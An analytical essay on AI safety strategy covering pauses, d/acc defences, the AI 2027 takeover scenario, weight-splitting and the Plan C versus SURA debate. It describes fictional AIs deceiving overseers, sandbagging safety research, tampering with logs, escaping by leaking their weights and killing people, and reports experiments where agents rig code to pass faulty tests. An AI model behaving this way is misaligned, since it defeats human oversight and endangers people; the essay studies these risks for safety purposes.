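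*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting what companies do with their computers instead of switching them off. Auditors would check that each company used no more than 15% of its computing power to make AI more capable. The rest could go to serving customers or safety research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that starting in January 2027 would gain a year, which they consider too little unless governments use that time to agree on something more lasting. The soft pause could gain one or two years, but unlike the audits, it would first require manufacturers to fit the chips to most of the world's data centres.

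Amodei also asks what people would do with the extra time. He argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too simple for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, so he would spend an extra year or two learning to make AI itself safe. Buterin would use the time mainly to strengthen everything that a dangerous AI might attack.

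## What defence can do if the leading AI is misaligned

Clean air and secure software should work well against a criminal with a good AI model, partly because the defenders can use a better one. If the most capable AI is the attacker, the defenders have only weaker systems, and they may have asked the attacker to design their defences. This is the central objection to d/acc, which offers a much clearer defence against people who misuse AI than against a misaligned frontier model.

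### The takeover in AI 2027

Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) describe such an attack in the "race" ending of *AI 2027*. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its research, and in autumn 2027 it has Agent-4, which is far better at AI research than any human. During training Agent-4 has learned to seek knowledge and power, and it cares little for its makers' rules. Some staff suspect this, but a Chinese rival, DeepCent, is only two months behind, and a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, whose one goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 gives such good advice that politicians and generals hand it more and more control, and it makes a secret bargain with DeepCent's AI, which is also misaligned. In 2029 the two countries replace both systems with a shared one,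 Consensus-1, which they believe will keep the peace. By mid-2030 people are in the way of its factories, so it releases a dozen biological weapons that spread quietly, triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones to kill the survivors.

Buterin grants the scenario's events up to the attack, including its fast AI progress and its premise that superintelligent AI is dangerous by default, but asks why the attack is so easy. By 2029 the scenario has cures for cancer and ageing, and people can upload their minds to computers, yet everyone except the leading AI has roughly today's defences. He considers what happens when "instead of just one side getting AI superpowers, both sides do". If the world's strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in people's buildings.

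He names three conditions for this to work. Physical security must be run by local authorities that Consensus-1 does not all control. Consensus-1 must be unable to hack into every country's defences at once. It must also be unable to shape what people read so thoroughly that nobody wants to defend themselves. He thinks the first condition could go either way, since governments might get lazy and all buy their security from one company.

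Kokotajlo saw no contradiction in the story. He imagines the leading companies spending 2028 buying, joining or crushing their competitors. Nearly all the new technology then comes from OpenBrain's and DeepCent's AIs, and no second-strongest AI is left to install the lamps.

Put together, Buterin's stated conditions and the assumptions behind them come to five premises:

1. Defenders have AI comparable to the attacker's.
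2. They install their defences before the attack.
3. The leading AI cannot sabotage those defences.
4. At least some of the defenders' AI is loyal to them.
5. A likely partial failure deters the leading AI from attacking.

Much depends on the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A slow takeoff with several evenly matched companies would do a lot to help defenders obtain AI comparable to the misaligned one, install defences in time and protect them from sabotage. It would not by itself make any AI loyal or make a desperate AI cautious.

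### Keeping up with the leader

Kokotajlo thinks a six-month lead is probably too big for the defenders to overcome. In *AI 2027*, the first half of 2028 is like a century for the group of Agent-5 copies. He would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of each other throughout. Even then, at least one of them would need a trustworthy AI, and he expects that building one would delay a company by more than three months, so the careful company would tend to fall behind.

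Tom Davidson, who studies how fast a takeoff might be, replied in the same thread that a delay of six months seems fine, because building new infrastructure takes years, and so does an AI takeover. The dates in *AI 2027* support him. OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 in November 2027 and the attack comes in mid-2030, so a rival that matched Agent-5 six months later would still have about two years. His argument works well for an attack that needs factories and robots, but it is much weaker for hacking, because copying software takes almost no time.

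Kokotajlo also argued that a country could survive the first attack and still lose the war. Even if France made its power grid impossible to hack, it would still have to beat an army of robots and drones from the world's two largest economies. Buterin's condition about local control partly answers this, because under it no single AI would command such an army. Lukas Finnveden, another researcher in the thread, doubted that police forces could stand up to a national military, and suggested giving different military units AIs from different companies. Kokotajlo agreed that the United States could do this but expected that it wouldn't, because it would slow the race with China and because by then its leaders would trust OpenBrain's AI.

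Outsiders cannot easily judge whether anyone is pulling ahead like this today. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers catch up. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. Anthropic's reason for secrecy is sensible, since publishing its methods would speed up the race, but defenders would probably learn too late that a leader was getting away.

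### Installing defences in time

Buterin and Kokotajlo agree that defence does better if superintelligence takes longer to arrive. Buterin expected it after 2027. Kokotajlo and his co-authors thought 2027 was the most likely year when they published, but their median estimates were somewhat later.

Kokotajlo and Buterin disagree about the order of events in a fast takeoff. Kokotajlo predicted that anyone who wrote out Buterin's plan in detail would get stuck on the AI advisers meant to protect people from persuasion. He thought nobody would be able to build them until 2028, when Agent-5 might already be undermining the attempt. This is a serious problem for any defence that requires AI nearly as good as the attacker's, but people can install ultraviolet lamps, air filters and secure hospital software before superintelligence exists. The obstacles to installing them are lack of money and neglect.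 Yudkowsky objects that nobody bothers to build defences in advance, but that would be true in a slow takeoff too.

People are more likely to neglect defence when the AI behaves well. In AI 2027, Agent-5 and Consensus-1 spend more than two years curing diseases and making people rich, while the people who warned about them are mocked. The scenario deliberately gives Agent-5 no power to hypnotise anybody. Agent-5 is very good at ordinary lobbying, and AI 2027 says the story would hold up even if it were only as good as a typical corporate lobbyist. This is a difficult case for the personal AI adviser Buterin wants everybody to have, because most of Agent-5's advice is excellent and the harm comes from relying on it.

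### Sabotage

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, argued in the thread that the attackers would be making the defences. In the scenario, all the best AIs are allied, so if a defensive technology stood in the way of a takeover, they could fail to produce it or make a poor version.

Davidson thought holding back would be risky for the AI. It would sometimes miss an idea it ought to have had, and people who noticed could train the behaviour away, perhaps along with the misalignment. He suggested that OpenBrain's staff ask the AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the experts came up with a great idea that the AI had left out, that would be some evidence that the AI was holding back.

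Kokotajlo replied that people are bad at drawing this sort of conclusion, citing OpenAI as an example. If its leaders cared a lot about preventing concentrated power, they would be spending money on new ways to govern the company and lobbying to make them compulsory. They mostly aren't, but nobody treats this as proof of bad intentions, because there is no consensus that they obviously should. OpenBrain's AI could likewise run plenty of showy d/acc projects and neglect only the ones that would stop it.

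Finnveden objected that a few non-profits cannot change OpenAI, but the American government and most of civil society together probably could, and a company's power over its own AI is more like the second case. Kokotajlo granted that the situation would be different if everyone at OpenBrain wanted d/acc and distrusted the AI. He had been imagining a few worried junior employees whose leaders trusted the AI. Davidson thought OpenBrain was unlikely to put in that much effort.

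The test also gets weaker as AI improves, because human experts can recognise a missing idea only if they could have had it themselves. *AI 2027* describes a cleverer test, in which researchers add random noise to copies of Agent-4. The copies get better at some safety research, as would be expected if Agent-4 had been using some of its ability to do that research badly. The committee sees this evidence and still votes to continue.

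AI companies already have to make judgements of this kind about real models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives eight claims to support its view that the risk from misalignment is low. One concerns "diffuse sandbagging", deliberate underperformance spread over many tasks. Anthropic thinks its precautions would probably prevent a catastrophe from this if it already knows about the misalignment or if the misalignment appears only in some situations. If the misalignment is hidden and affects everything a model does, as with Agent-4, it considers its precautions only "somewhat likely" to work, though it judges that kind of misalignment very unlikely to exist.

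Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

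The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues kept all their conclusions. Their reason for judging the risk low is uncomfortable for Buterin. If people are safe because the models are weak, they will become less safe as the models improve, unless the ways of checking the models improve too.

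Sabotage is most dangerous when defenders have only one capable AI to consult. If OpenBrain's AI left out an important vaccine, a rival company's AI could suggest it. Having several comparable developers would therefore give defenders considerable protection, as long as the rivals' AIs were not also sabotaging them.

### Whether any AI is loyal

Kokotajlo's objection to the fourth premise is that nobody in the "race" ending learns to make AI loyal. Academics or small companies might manage it for a weaker system in 2028, but that would be too late, and OpenBrain's AI might hinder them with regulation and distractions. His co-author Lifland thought that being able to tell whether an AI was loyal mattered more. That seems right, because a government that could reliably spot a misaligned AI could refuse to use it, even without knowing how to build a better one.

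More leading AI companies would not necessarily help. Demski wrote that even hundreds or thousands of them would train their systems by similar methods on similar data, so the systems might share the same faults. Finnveden added that several superintelligences, all misaligned, would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the gains.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides some evidence about how faults spread between AI systems. It reports 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The experiments used 20,111 AI agents and six frontier models. Each agent had to write a program for a problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. Agents were told not to rig the code to pass and to report a task they couldn't complete.

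Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams, where each could read what its teammates had submitted. Of the agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, Vaid planted one cheater and let each agent see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

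An experiment by Vaid bears directly on sabotage. An AI reviewer, the same OpenAI model as the workers, decided which submissions to accept and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. So copies of one model do not automatically cover for each other, which is encouraging for Davidson's idea of catching a misbehaving AI. However, 59 of the 172 workers who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated, although the record nearly always showed it as rejected.

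Early warnings from honest agents greatly reduced cheating. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning cut this to 12, and two cut it to 2. But once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% still cheated after a warning. Defenders who want AIs to monitor each other would benefit from letting honest ones warn others before anyone approves the work.

The results also differ between companies. All the OpenAI models that Vaid tested copied accepted cheats, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never did, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This counts against the strong version of Demski's argument, since similar methods and data did not produce identical behaviour. However, Vaid cites another team's finding that, among earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. A defender therefore could not choose one company's models and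 stop checking them.

About 80% of the agents were copies of one OpenAI model, and every task was a programming problem. The habit was also shallow in some ways, since all 3,055 agents followed the rule when the networks moved on to a second problem. Most importantly, Vaid's agents needed only to read a file to copy the shortcut, while Finnveden's misaligned AIs would have to recognise a common interest, hide it from people and keep their promises to each other. The experiments are therefore better evidence that AIs can go wrong together by accident than that they would conspire.

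### Deals with misaligned AIs

Davidson asked why misaligned AIs would collude with each other instead of with people. A single group of them could expose a plot by informing on the rest, and people could openly offer a reward for doing so. People also have courts and a good record of honouring contracts, whereas an AI planning a coup has to break the law and lie, which makes its promises less believable. He compared such a coup to revolutions, in which the winners often turn on each other.

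Finnveden favoured offering deals, but didn't think they would reliably prevent a takeover. He doubted that people would credibly offer AIs a large share of all future resources, and thought that giving away that much would itself be a serious loss. He also thought that once AIs became capable enough, people would be unable to judge which of them was telling the truth about the others. Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, argued that people could not enforce any deal with a superintelligence, and that if they asked it for tools to check that it was keeping its word, it would supply rigged ones.

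Davidson replied that a few people could make an offer without all of humanity agreeing, and that an AI with modest wants might settle for little. Finnveden conceded that such an AI might be happy with a big Bitcoin wallet. But Davidson accepted that superintelligent AIs would eventually be competent enough to make useful deals with each other, while people might well not be competent enough to take part. The case for deals is therefore strongest early on, while people can still check what an AI tells them.

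### The rival scenario

Kokotajlo shared Buterin's worry that people treat building one dominant, well-behaved AI as the only way forward, and he agreed with Buterin's warning about hostility to open source. He also had a gut feeling that events would be less clean than in *AI 2027*, perhaps with a messy war instead of one sudden strike. But he still thought humanity's prospects would be grim once a company and its government trusted a deceptive superintelligence.

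He challenged Buterin to write his own version of the story, with one page on defensive technology that people could start building now, one on where events diverge from *AI 2027*, and one to three, running to about 2035, on how the misaligned AIs fail to take over. He later asked Davidson for a five-page version. Neither seems to have published a full scenario. One reader did write a timeline in Buterin's spirit, in which killings by robots and an engineered pandemic frighten America and China into a pause in 2029. Kokotajlo found it implausible from early 2028 onwards, because a misaligned AI clever enough to take over would have no reason to murder people while they could still shut it down. Defensive technology also plays little part in that timeline.

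The closest thing to a test of Buterin's argument came from Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project. Its *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a story in which two American companies are only a month behind OpenBrain, and one of them, Elaris Labs, has a mostly loyal AI called Elara-3. The story therefore starts from Buterin's hardest premise, that AI can be made loyal, which its author is more optimistic about than the rest of the team.

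Agent-4, which expects OpenBrain to shut it down, lets Chinese hackers steal its weights and joins forces with the misaligned AI it finds in China. The American government gets Elara-3 and Agent-4 to examine each other. Elara-3 tells the truth, but Agent-4 is cleverer and has tampered with its own logs, so the human experts find the results ambiguous. The government shuts Agent-4 down anyway, but Agent-4 escapes and posts its weights on every site it can reach, and more than a dozen countries that distrust America start running it.

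People survive in the scenario, partly because America has more computers and Elara-3 catches up. But the peace depends on stifling surveillance and on shutting down roughly 90% of the world's AI computing power for several months, a cut about as deep as Buterin's soft pause. The checks on computers work only because people had invested in them beforehand. The misaligned AIs also get three-quarters of the universe outside Earth, under a deal that most of humanity never hears about.

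Kokotajlo liked the story but found its sequence of crises and treaties a bit too fast and too optimistic. In July 2026 his team published a hopeful scenario, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes as a wish list, not a prediction. In Plan A, AI development pauses in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as good as the top human experts. According to a summary of an interview by Rodriguez and Cox, the team gives something like Plan A a 5–20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo thinks the chance of total catastrophe would still be about 15% if it did.

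### When a likely failure deters

Buterin's last premise requires less of defence than the others do. He concedes that a full biological war with an AI would be extremely dangerous whatever people did. But he argues that an AI already in a powerful position has a lot to lose, so a high chance that its attack would partly fail might deter it.

How much defence helps depends on what the AI expects if it doesn't attack. Suppose it values a successful takeover at 100 points, a failed one at 0 and carrying on peacefully at W. Attacking makes sense only if its chance of success, as a percentage, is higher than W. An AI that runs much of the economy and expects to keep doing so might put W at 90, so defences that cut its chance of success to 80% would deter it. An AI that expects its developers to replace it next month might put W at 5, and would attack even with only a 10% chance of success.

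The AIs in the AI Futures Project's story are close to the second case. They put their chance of taking over at 10%, expect America to overtake them soon, and are prepared to fight if they cannot get a deal. Deterrence works on them only because Elara-3 offers something better than waiting.

An AI may postpone its attack even when it is in the stronger position. Consensus-1 waits unusually long before it betrays anyone, because it wants to be sure of winning and gets stronger every month. Better defences would make it wait longer, which helps if people use the time to find out that it is misaligned. But the AI could use the same time to weaken the defences, so they deter it only as long as people can protect them from sabotage.

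Deterrence can therefore fail in a slow takeoff as well as a fast one. Having several closely matched companies would make it easier for defenders to keep up and to check one AI's work with another's. But those companies would also replace their models every few months, so more AIs would have little to lose.

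## One careful leader or several comparable developers

People who think advanced AI could kill everyone disagree about whether it would be safer to have one careful company in the lead or several closely matched ones. Buterin prefers several, while Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, would rather keep open the chance for the most careful companies to get ahead. They argued about it publicly in late 2026.

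### The balance of power

In his reply to *AI 2027*, Buterin says that whether the leading AI could easily eliminate everyone else is a "knob" that people can turn. If defence is hopeless only when one developer is far ahead, then keeping the others close behind is a safety measure.

He therefore advises well-meaning people not to join a leading AI company to help it win faster. He considers the American companies' talk of racing to beat China dangerous for the same reason. He also supports "Public AI" initiatives, partly so that the people who run infrastructure have good tools of their own.

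Buterin distrusts even a careful leader. If everyone relies on one company's AI and it turns out to be misaligned, nobody has the means to resist it. Governments would probably press the leader to work closely with the military, and he thinks this would make many ways of keeping the AI safe less likely to work. Even in the happier ending of *AI 2027*, people keep depending on the loyalty of a single superintelligent mind, and he cannot see how they would ever stop.

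His argument depends on how often loyal AIs would defeat misaligned ones, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose each developer has a 20% chance of building a misaligned AI, and that nobody can contain a misaligned AI that is far ahead. With one developer far ahead, the risk of catastrophe is 20%. With three evenly matched developers whose failures are independent, there is a 49% chance that at least one builds a misaligned AI, but less than a 1% chance that all three do. That leaves a 48% chance that at least one loyal AI faces at least one misaligned AI. Three developers are safer than one if the loyal side wins more than about 60% of those contests.

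The 60% figure is probably too low. Companies in a close race are likely to hurry, and if hurrying raises each one's chance of failure to 30%, the loyal side has to win about 73% of the time. Developers who use similar methods may also fail together, and their misaligned systems might then cooperate. If all three always succeed or fail together, three hurried developers are worse than one careful one. However, the calculation leaves out the risk that a leader with a perfectly obedient AI uses it to dominate everyone else.

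### What a lead buys

The case for a leader is that a company needs spare time to work on safety. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, argues that companies can reduce the risk of disaster by monitoring their AI more during training, or by stopping when something looks dangerous. Both are costly, so a company needs a lead over its rivals and some market power to do them. Decker expects that if the leaders paused now, the companies behind them would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate work, sponsored the post, though Decker says the views in it are independent.

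Decker also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone for at least the next three years. That makes a lead today less valuable, because the company would have to keep it for years before it mattered.

Current leads also look too short. If Kokotajlo is right that making an AI trustworthy would delay a company by more than three months, even the open-weight developers might catch up. The real lead may be longer, because companies have unreleased models. But anyone who relies on a lead for safety has a reason to want it longer, which means going faster or holding the others back.

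### Plan C and SURA

Alexander's *Against SURA*, from autumn 2026, defends the hope of using such a lead. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". Alexander's definition, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026), has three parts. Companies that take the danger seriously must stop, even if they expect the race to continue without them. Their worried employees must quit, even if they work on safety or think their employer is better than its competitors. Worried countries must ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if others carry on.

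Alexander says people should first try for a global pause, and he calls the various plans for one Plan A. But he thinks it will probably fail, so he wants a fallback, Plan C. In Plan C, the companies that care most about safety stay in the race, build up a lead, and use it to make their AI safe before the others catch up.

Plan A needs public concern, informed politicians and technology for checking that everyone has stopped, while Plan C needs leading companies full of people who care about safety. Alexander objects that SURA takes those people out of the companies to improve the odds of Plan A, and he thinks it may even hurt Plan A. In his view, SURA makes sense only if some combination of four things is true: making AI safe under Plan C is close to hopeless, racing is wrong whatever its results, racing uses up valuable time, and resignations help to bring about a pause.

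This is a serious argument. If a careful company built superintelligence first in most of the worlds where people survive, then persuading the careful people to leave could be a terrible mistake. Plan C can also turn out well without dozens of governments agreeing.

### Objections from the safety side

Mowshowitz rejects much of this without appealing to openness or decentralisation. He starts from the view that someone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. He accepts what he considers Alexander's best point, which is that a global pause is the best plan but will probably not happen, so a large share of good outcomes would come from Plan C.

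He disputes the claim that SURA ruins Plan C. An extreme version of SURA might, if every worried employee left at once. He expects reasonable versions to help Plan C on balance, though he admits the effect is unclear. He also thinks people who raise the alarm as they leave major labs obviously achieve something. Work on the two plans can support each other, so one person can lobby for a treaty while another works on safety inside a company. He is unsure how hard it would be to make AI safe under Plan C, and he respects people who think it is close to hopeless.

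Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, says Alexander attacks a weak version of the unilateral pause. Irving, who has worked on AI safety at OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute, describes a better one. A company announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller experiments too. It defines the pause itself, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with its rivals. It moves the affected staff to safety research or products, and resumes training if the others do not pause too.

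Alexander could reply that a company should first ask its rivals to promise to pause if it does. Irving doubts that such promises are easier to get, because each company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about whether the others had stopped, which companies seldom do. The company in Irving's plan faces the same ambiguity when it decides whether to resume, but by then it has at least shown that a pause is possible.

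Trying Irving's plan uses up part of a company's lead. A company that is three months ahead and pauses for three months may have no lead left at the critical moment. Someone who thinks current leads are too short to matter would therefore see little loss in the plan, while someone counting on Plan C would see a large one.

### Weapons that favour the good side

Buterin answered Alexander on 28 November with *Contra Scott on SURA*, which draws much of its case from Alexander's own essays of the 2010s. In one, Alexander distinguishes symmetric weapons, which work equally well for good and bad people, from asymmetric ones, which work better for good people. Violence is symmetric because a bad person's punches hurt as much as a good person's, while logical debate is asymmetric because, under ideal conditions, the side that is right can produce better evidence.

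Buterin argues that Plan C is a symmetric weapon. A company gets ahead by having more money, computers and talented staff, none of which shows that it deserves to lead, and any company can say that it is one of the good ones. He compares Plan C to an openly domineering post by an American technology entrepreneur and says that the two differ in tone but are basically the same plan: "we are the good guys", so we should get there first.

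Buterin also thinks that most conflicts are not between right and wrong. He cites the dispute over how large Bitcoin's blocks, and so its capacity, should be, in which both sides had sincere ideals but could not both win. If most conflicts are like this, a group that crushes its opponents because it is sure it is right will often destroy something equally valuable. Buterin believes that AI circles around San Francisco have moved from a "large-coalition" outlook to a "small-coalition" one. He seems to mean that they used to look for principles that nearly anyone could accept, and now look for ways to make their own side win.

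Buterin's test is good, but open release does not clearly pass it either. A published model works as well for a criminal as for a hospital, so it is a symmetric weapon too. Air filters pass easily because they are hard to use for attack. The moral argument therefore supports the defensive half of d/acc much better than open weights. It counts against one company having the most powerful AI, but it does not show that everyone should have it.

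### When several companies follow Plan C

Buterin's more practical objection is that Plan C stops working if more than one company follows it. According to EconoTimes, he argues that laboratories that all call themselves safety-focused might see each other's faster progress or weaker safeguards as threats, which would give each a reason to speed up.

Suppose company A is two months ahead of company B, both follow Plan C, and superintelligence is three years away. Without breaking its principles, each company works faster to gain ground on the other, and both reach superintelligence in about two years. A is still about two months ahead, so it has gained no time for safety work, and everyone else has lost a year in which to secure hospitals and clean the air in schools.

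Under Alexander's plan, the careful companies would agree to pause together before the dangerous point. This is possible, but by then the companies will have spent years competing, and each will know that stopping first is risky. Buterin expects the pressure to keep a lead to reward secrecy and narrower ideas of who can be trusted, which would make such an agreement harder to reach.

He also says Plan C assumes that a powerful system can be aligned at all, that researchers can separate its abilities from the properties that make it safe, and that the leader can stay in control of it during a high-pressure race. Even if these assumptions hold, he doubts that people in other countries would benefit. He says the big laboratories' plans for sharing the gains focus on their own countries' citizens and give nobody else an enforceable claim.

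That is one source of his sympathy for open-weight laboratories in China and elsewhere. He compares AI with the industrial revolution, when people outside Europe learned what it meant to face industrialised opponents without having industrialised themselves. He finds it hard to take seriously the term "distillation attackers", which critics use for companies that train models on the outputs of stronger ones. According to EconoTimes, he also thinks that nobody should judge all open-weight laboratories under one label. This argument is more about fairness and power than safety, and it is strongest if AI turns out to be no more important than the industrial revolution. If superintelligence is three years away, a Chinese laboratory close behind the leader is also another company that might build it carelessly.

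Governments could limit a hidden lead without requiring anyone to publish weights. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would require companies to let the public use a new model during the waiting period that Amodei proposed. No model could help build its successor until the company had offered it to users for at least 90 days. Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, thinks this would be extremely useful for improving alignment if it applied to the whole industry.

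Patel's rule would give defenders newer tools and let outsiders notice faults. It would also prevent a company from secretly using several generations of AI to build the next, which is how OpenBrain pulls ahead in *AI 2027*. The rule causes problems when a model seems too dangerous to release, as Claude Mythos Preview did. Anthropic would have had to choose between releasing the model to everyone and not using it for AI research. A careful company would wait, but one in a close race would be tempted to release it.

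### The argument over unilateral surrender

In a reply on Twitter, quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander repeats that his first choice is a mutual pause and his second is a pause among the most careful companies. He accepts that the second might fail, but he rejects the idea that people who tried and failed to make a deal should then urge the better side to surrender.

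He gives several comparisons. He thinks war is evil, but would not ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army. He wishes nobody had nuclear weapons, but does not think a country should scrap its own while its enemies keep theirs. He dislikes Twitter, but stays because bad people would dominate the discussion if honest ones left.

Pace, who helps to run LessWrong, offers other comparisons. In one, drug cartels in Mexico are arming themselves to overthrow the government, so a group of citizens arms itself to overthrow the government first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether the authorities, if they stop the cartels, should reward the militia or arrest it too. In another, firing more than 100 nuclear weapons would cause human extinction, and one country builds an arsenal to threaten the world before a worse country can.

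The comparisons differ in whether the better side's own actions are dangerous. A Ukrainian victory would not endanger Ukrainians or anyone else the way a Russian one would, but the militia's coup is dangerous even if it goes as planned, and so is the arsenal. Alexander's comparisons fit if a careful company is much less likely than a careless one to build an AI that kills everyone, and Pace's fit if the careful company is nearly as dangerous. So the moral dispute depends largely on the factual question of how much care reduces the danger, and Mowshowitz's uncertainty about that seems more reasonable than either set of comparisons.

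Buterin presents SURA, resigning and explaining why, as only one option for people who think their work is too dangerous. They could also move to work that is entirely for social benefit, or leave the field quietly.

### Splitting a model between three holders

In the last part of his essay, Buterin asks how he would approach safety if he expected superintelligence sooner and were more opposed to open weights, but kept the same ethics. His "transparent sandbox", which would divide a model's weights between jurisdictions, is an approach that fits those assumptions.

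One simple way to divide a language model's weights is by layer. The model processes text through a long series of layers, each of which passes a list of numbers to the next. If a model has 90 layers, holders in Zurich, Tokyo and São Paulo could keep 30 each. A user's question goes to Zurich, which sends its results to Tokyo, which sends its own to São Paulo. São Paulo produces one word of the answer and sends it back to Zurich, because the model uses that word to compute the next one.

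No holder can run the model alone, because Zurich has only the first layers, Tokyo the middle ones and São Paulo the last. A thief would have to break into all three sites to steal the whole model. Each holder could still tamper with its own layers, perhaps to make the model quietly favour its country, and the others could not check those layers without having the weights. They would need cryptographic proof that every site was running the agreed version, which would add to the cost. A holder could also record the numbers going in and out of its site and use them, with its own 30 layers, as a head start on building a complete model.

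If Tokyo refuses to take part, the model stops for everyone. That is useful if Tokyo has noticed something dangerous, but it harms a hospital that relies on the model if Tokyo is only trying to win a trade dispute. If each holder instead had two of the three parts, any two could run the model. One refusal would then not stop it, but two holders could shut out the third. Buterin's soft pause, which requires three signatures, has the same trade-off.

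The slowdown depends mostly on distance. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, and the loop through the three cities is nearly 38,000 kilometres, so each word takes at least 0.19 seconds longer. A model that takes 0.02 seconds per word in one data centre would take at least 0.21 seconds, about ten times as long.

| Where the holders are | Extra delay per word | Time for a task of 100,000 words |
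|---|---|---|
| One data centre | None | 33 minutes |
| Zurich, Paris and Amsterdam | 0.008 seconds | 46 minutes |
| Zurich, Tokyo and São Paulo | 0.19 seconds | 5 hours 50 minutes |

These are minimum times, since real cables do not run straight. Software that guesses several words ahead would reduce the delay. The sites could also serve many users at once, so the model's total output need not fall nearly as much as its speed. But a company whose AI agents take six hours to do a job will struggle to compete with one whose agents take half an hour. Choosing nearby cities would avoid most of the delay, though three close allies are more likely to act together against everybody else.

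Another problem with splitting finished weights is that a company that trains the model in its own data centres could keep a full copy. To prevent this, the holders would have to monitor the training or divide it between sites from the start. Dividing it is much harder than splitting finished weights, because computers exchange far more data during training than the three sites do in this example.

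### Shared control and open release

The three holders of a model in a sandbox would share control of it without releasing it openly, so ordinary users would depend on them for access, as with any closed model. Hugging Face's staff could not have run such a model on their own machines during the break-in, and nobody could adapt it to a minority language without permission. The holders could record requests, refuse dangerous ones and switch the model off.

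By proposing it, Buterin accepts that someone might reasonably think a model too dangerous to publish, and that d/acc should offer them something. He gives up private use and permanence, two of the best reasons for defenders to want open models, but keeps the protection against a monopoly. He is also closer to Alexander than the tone of their exchange suggests, since a group holding the world's best model would have a lead it could use to work on safety, though he still refuses to let one company have it.

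The sandbox would not restrict developers outside it. A company that kept its own model in one place would avoid the delays and arguments between holders, and its model might soon overtake the shared one. The holders could then work faster, which would put them in the same race as everyone else, or their governments could agree on limits for all developers, which is most of what Alexander means by Plan A.
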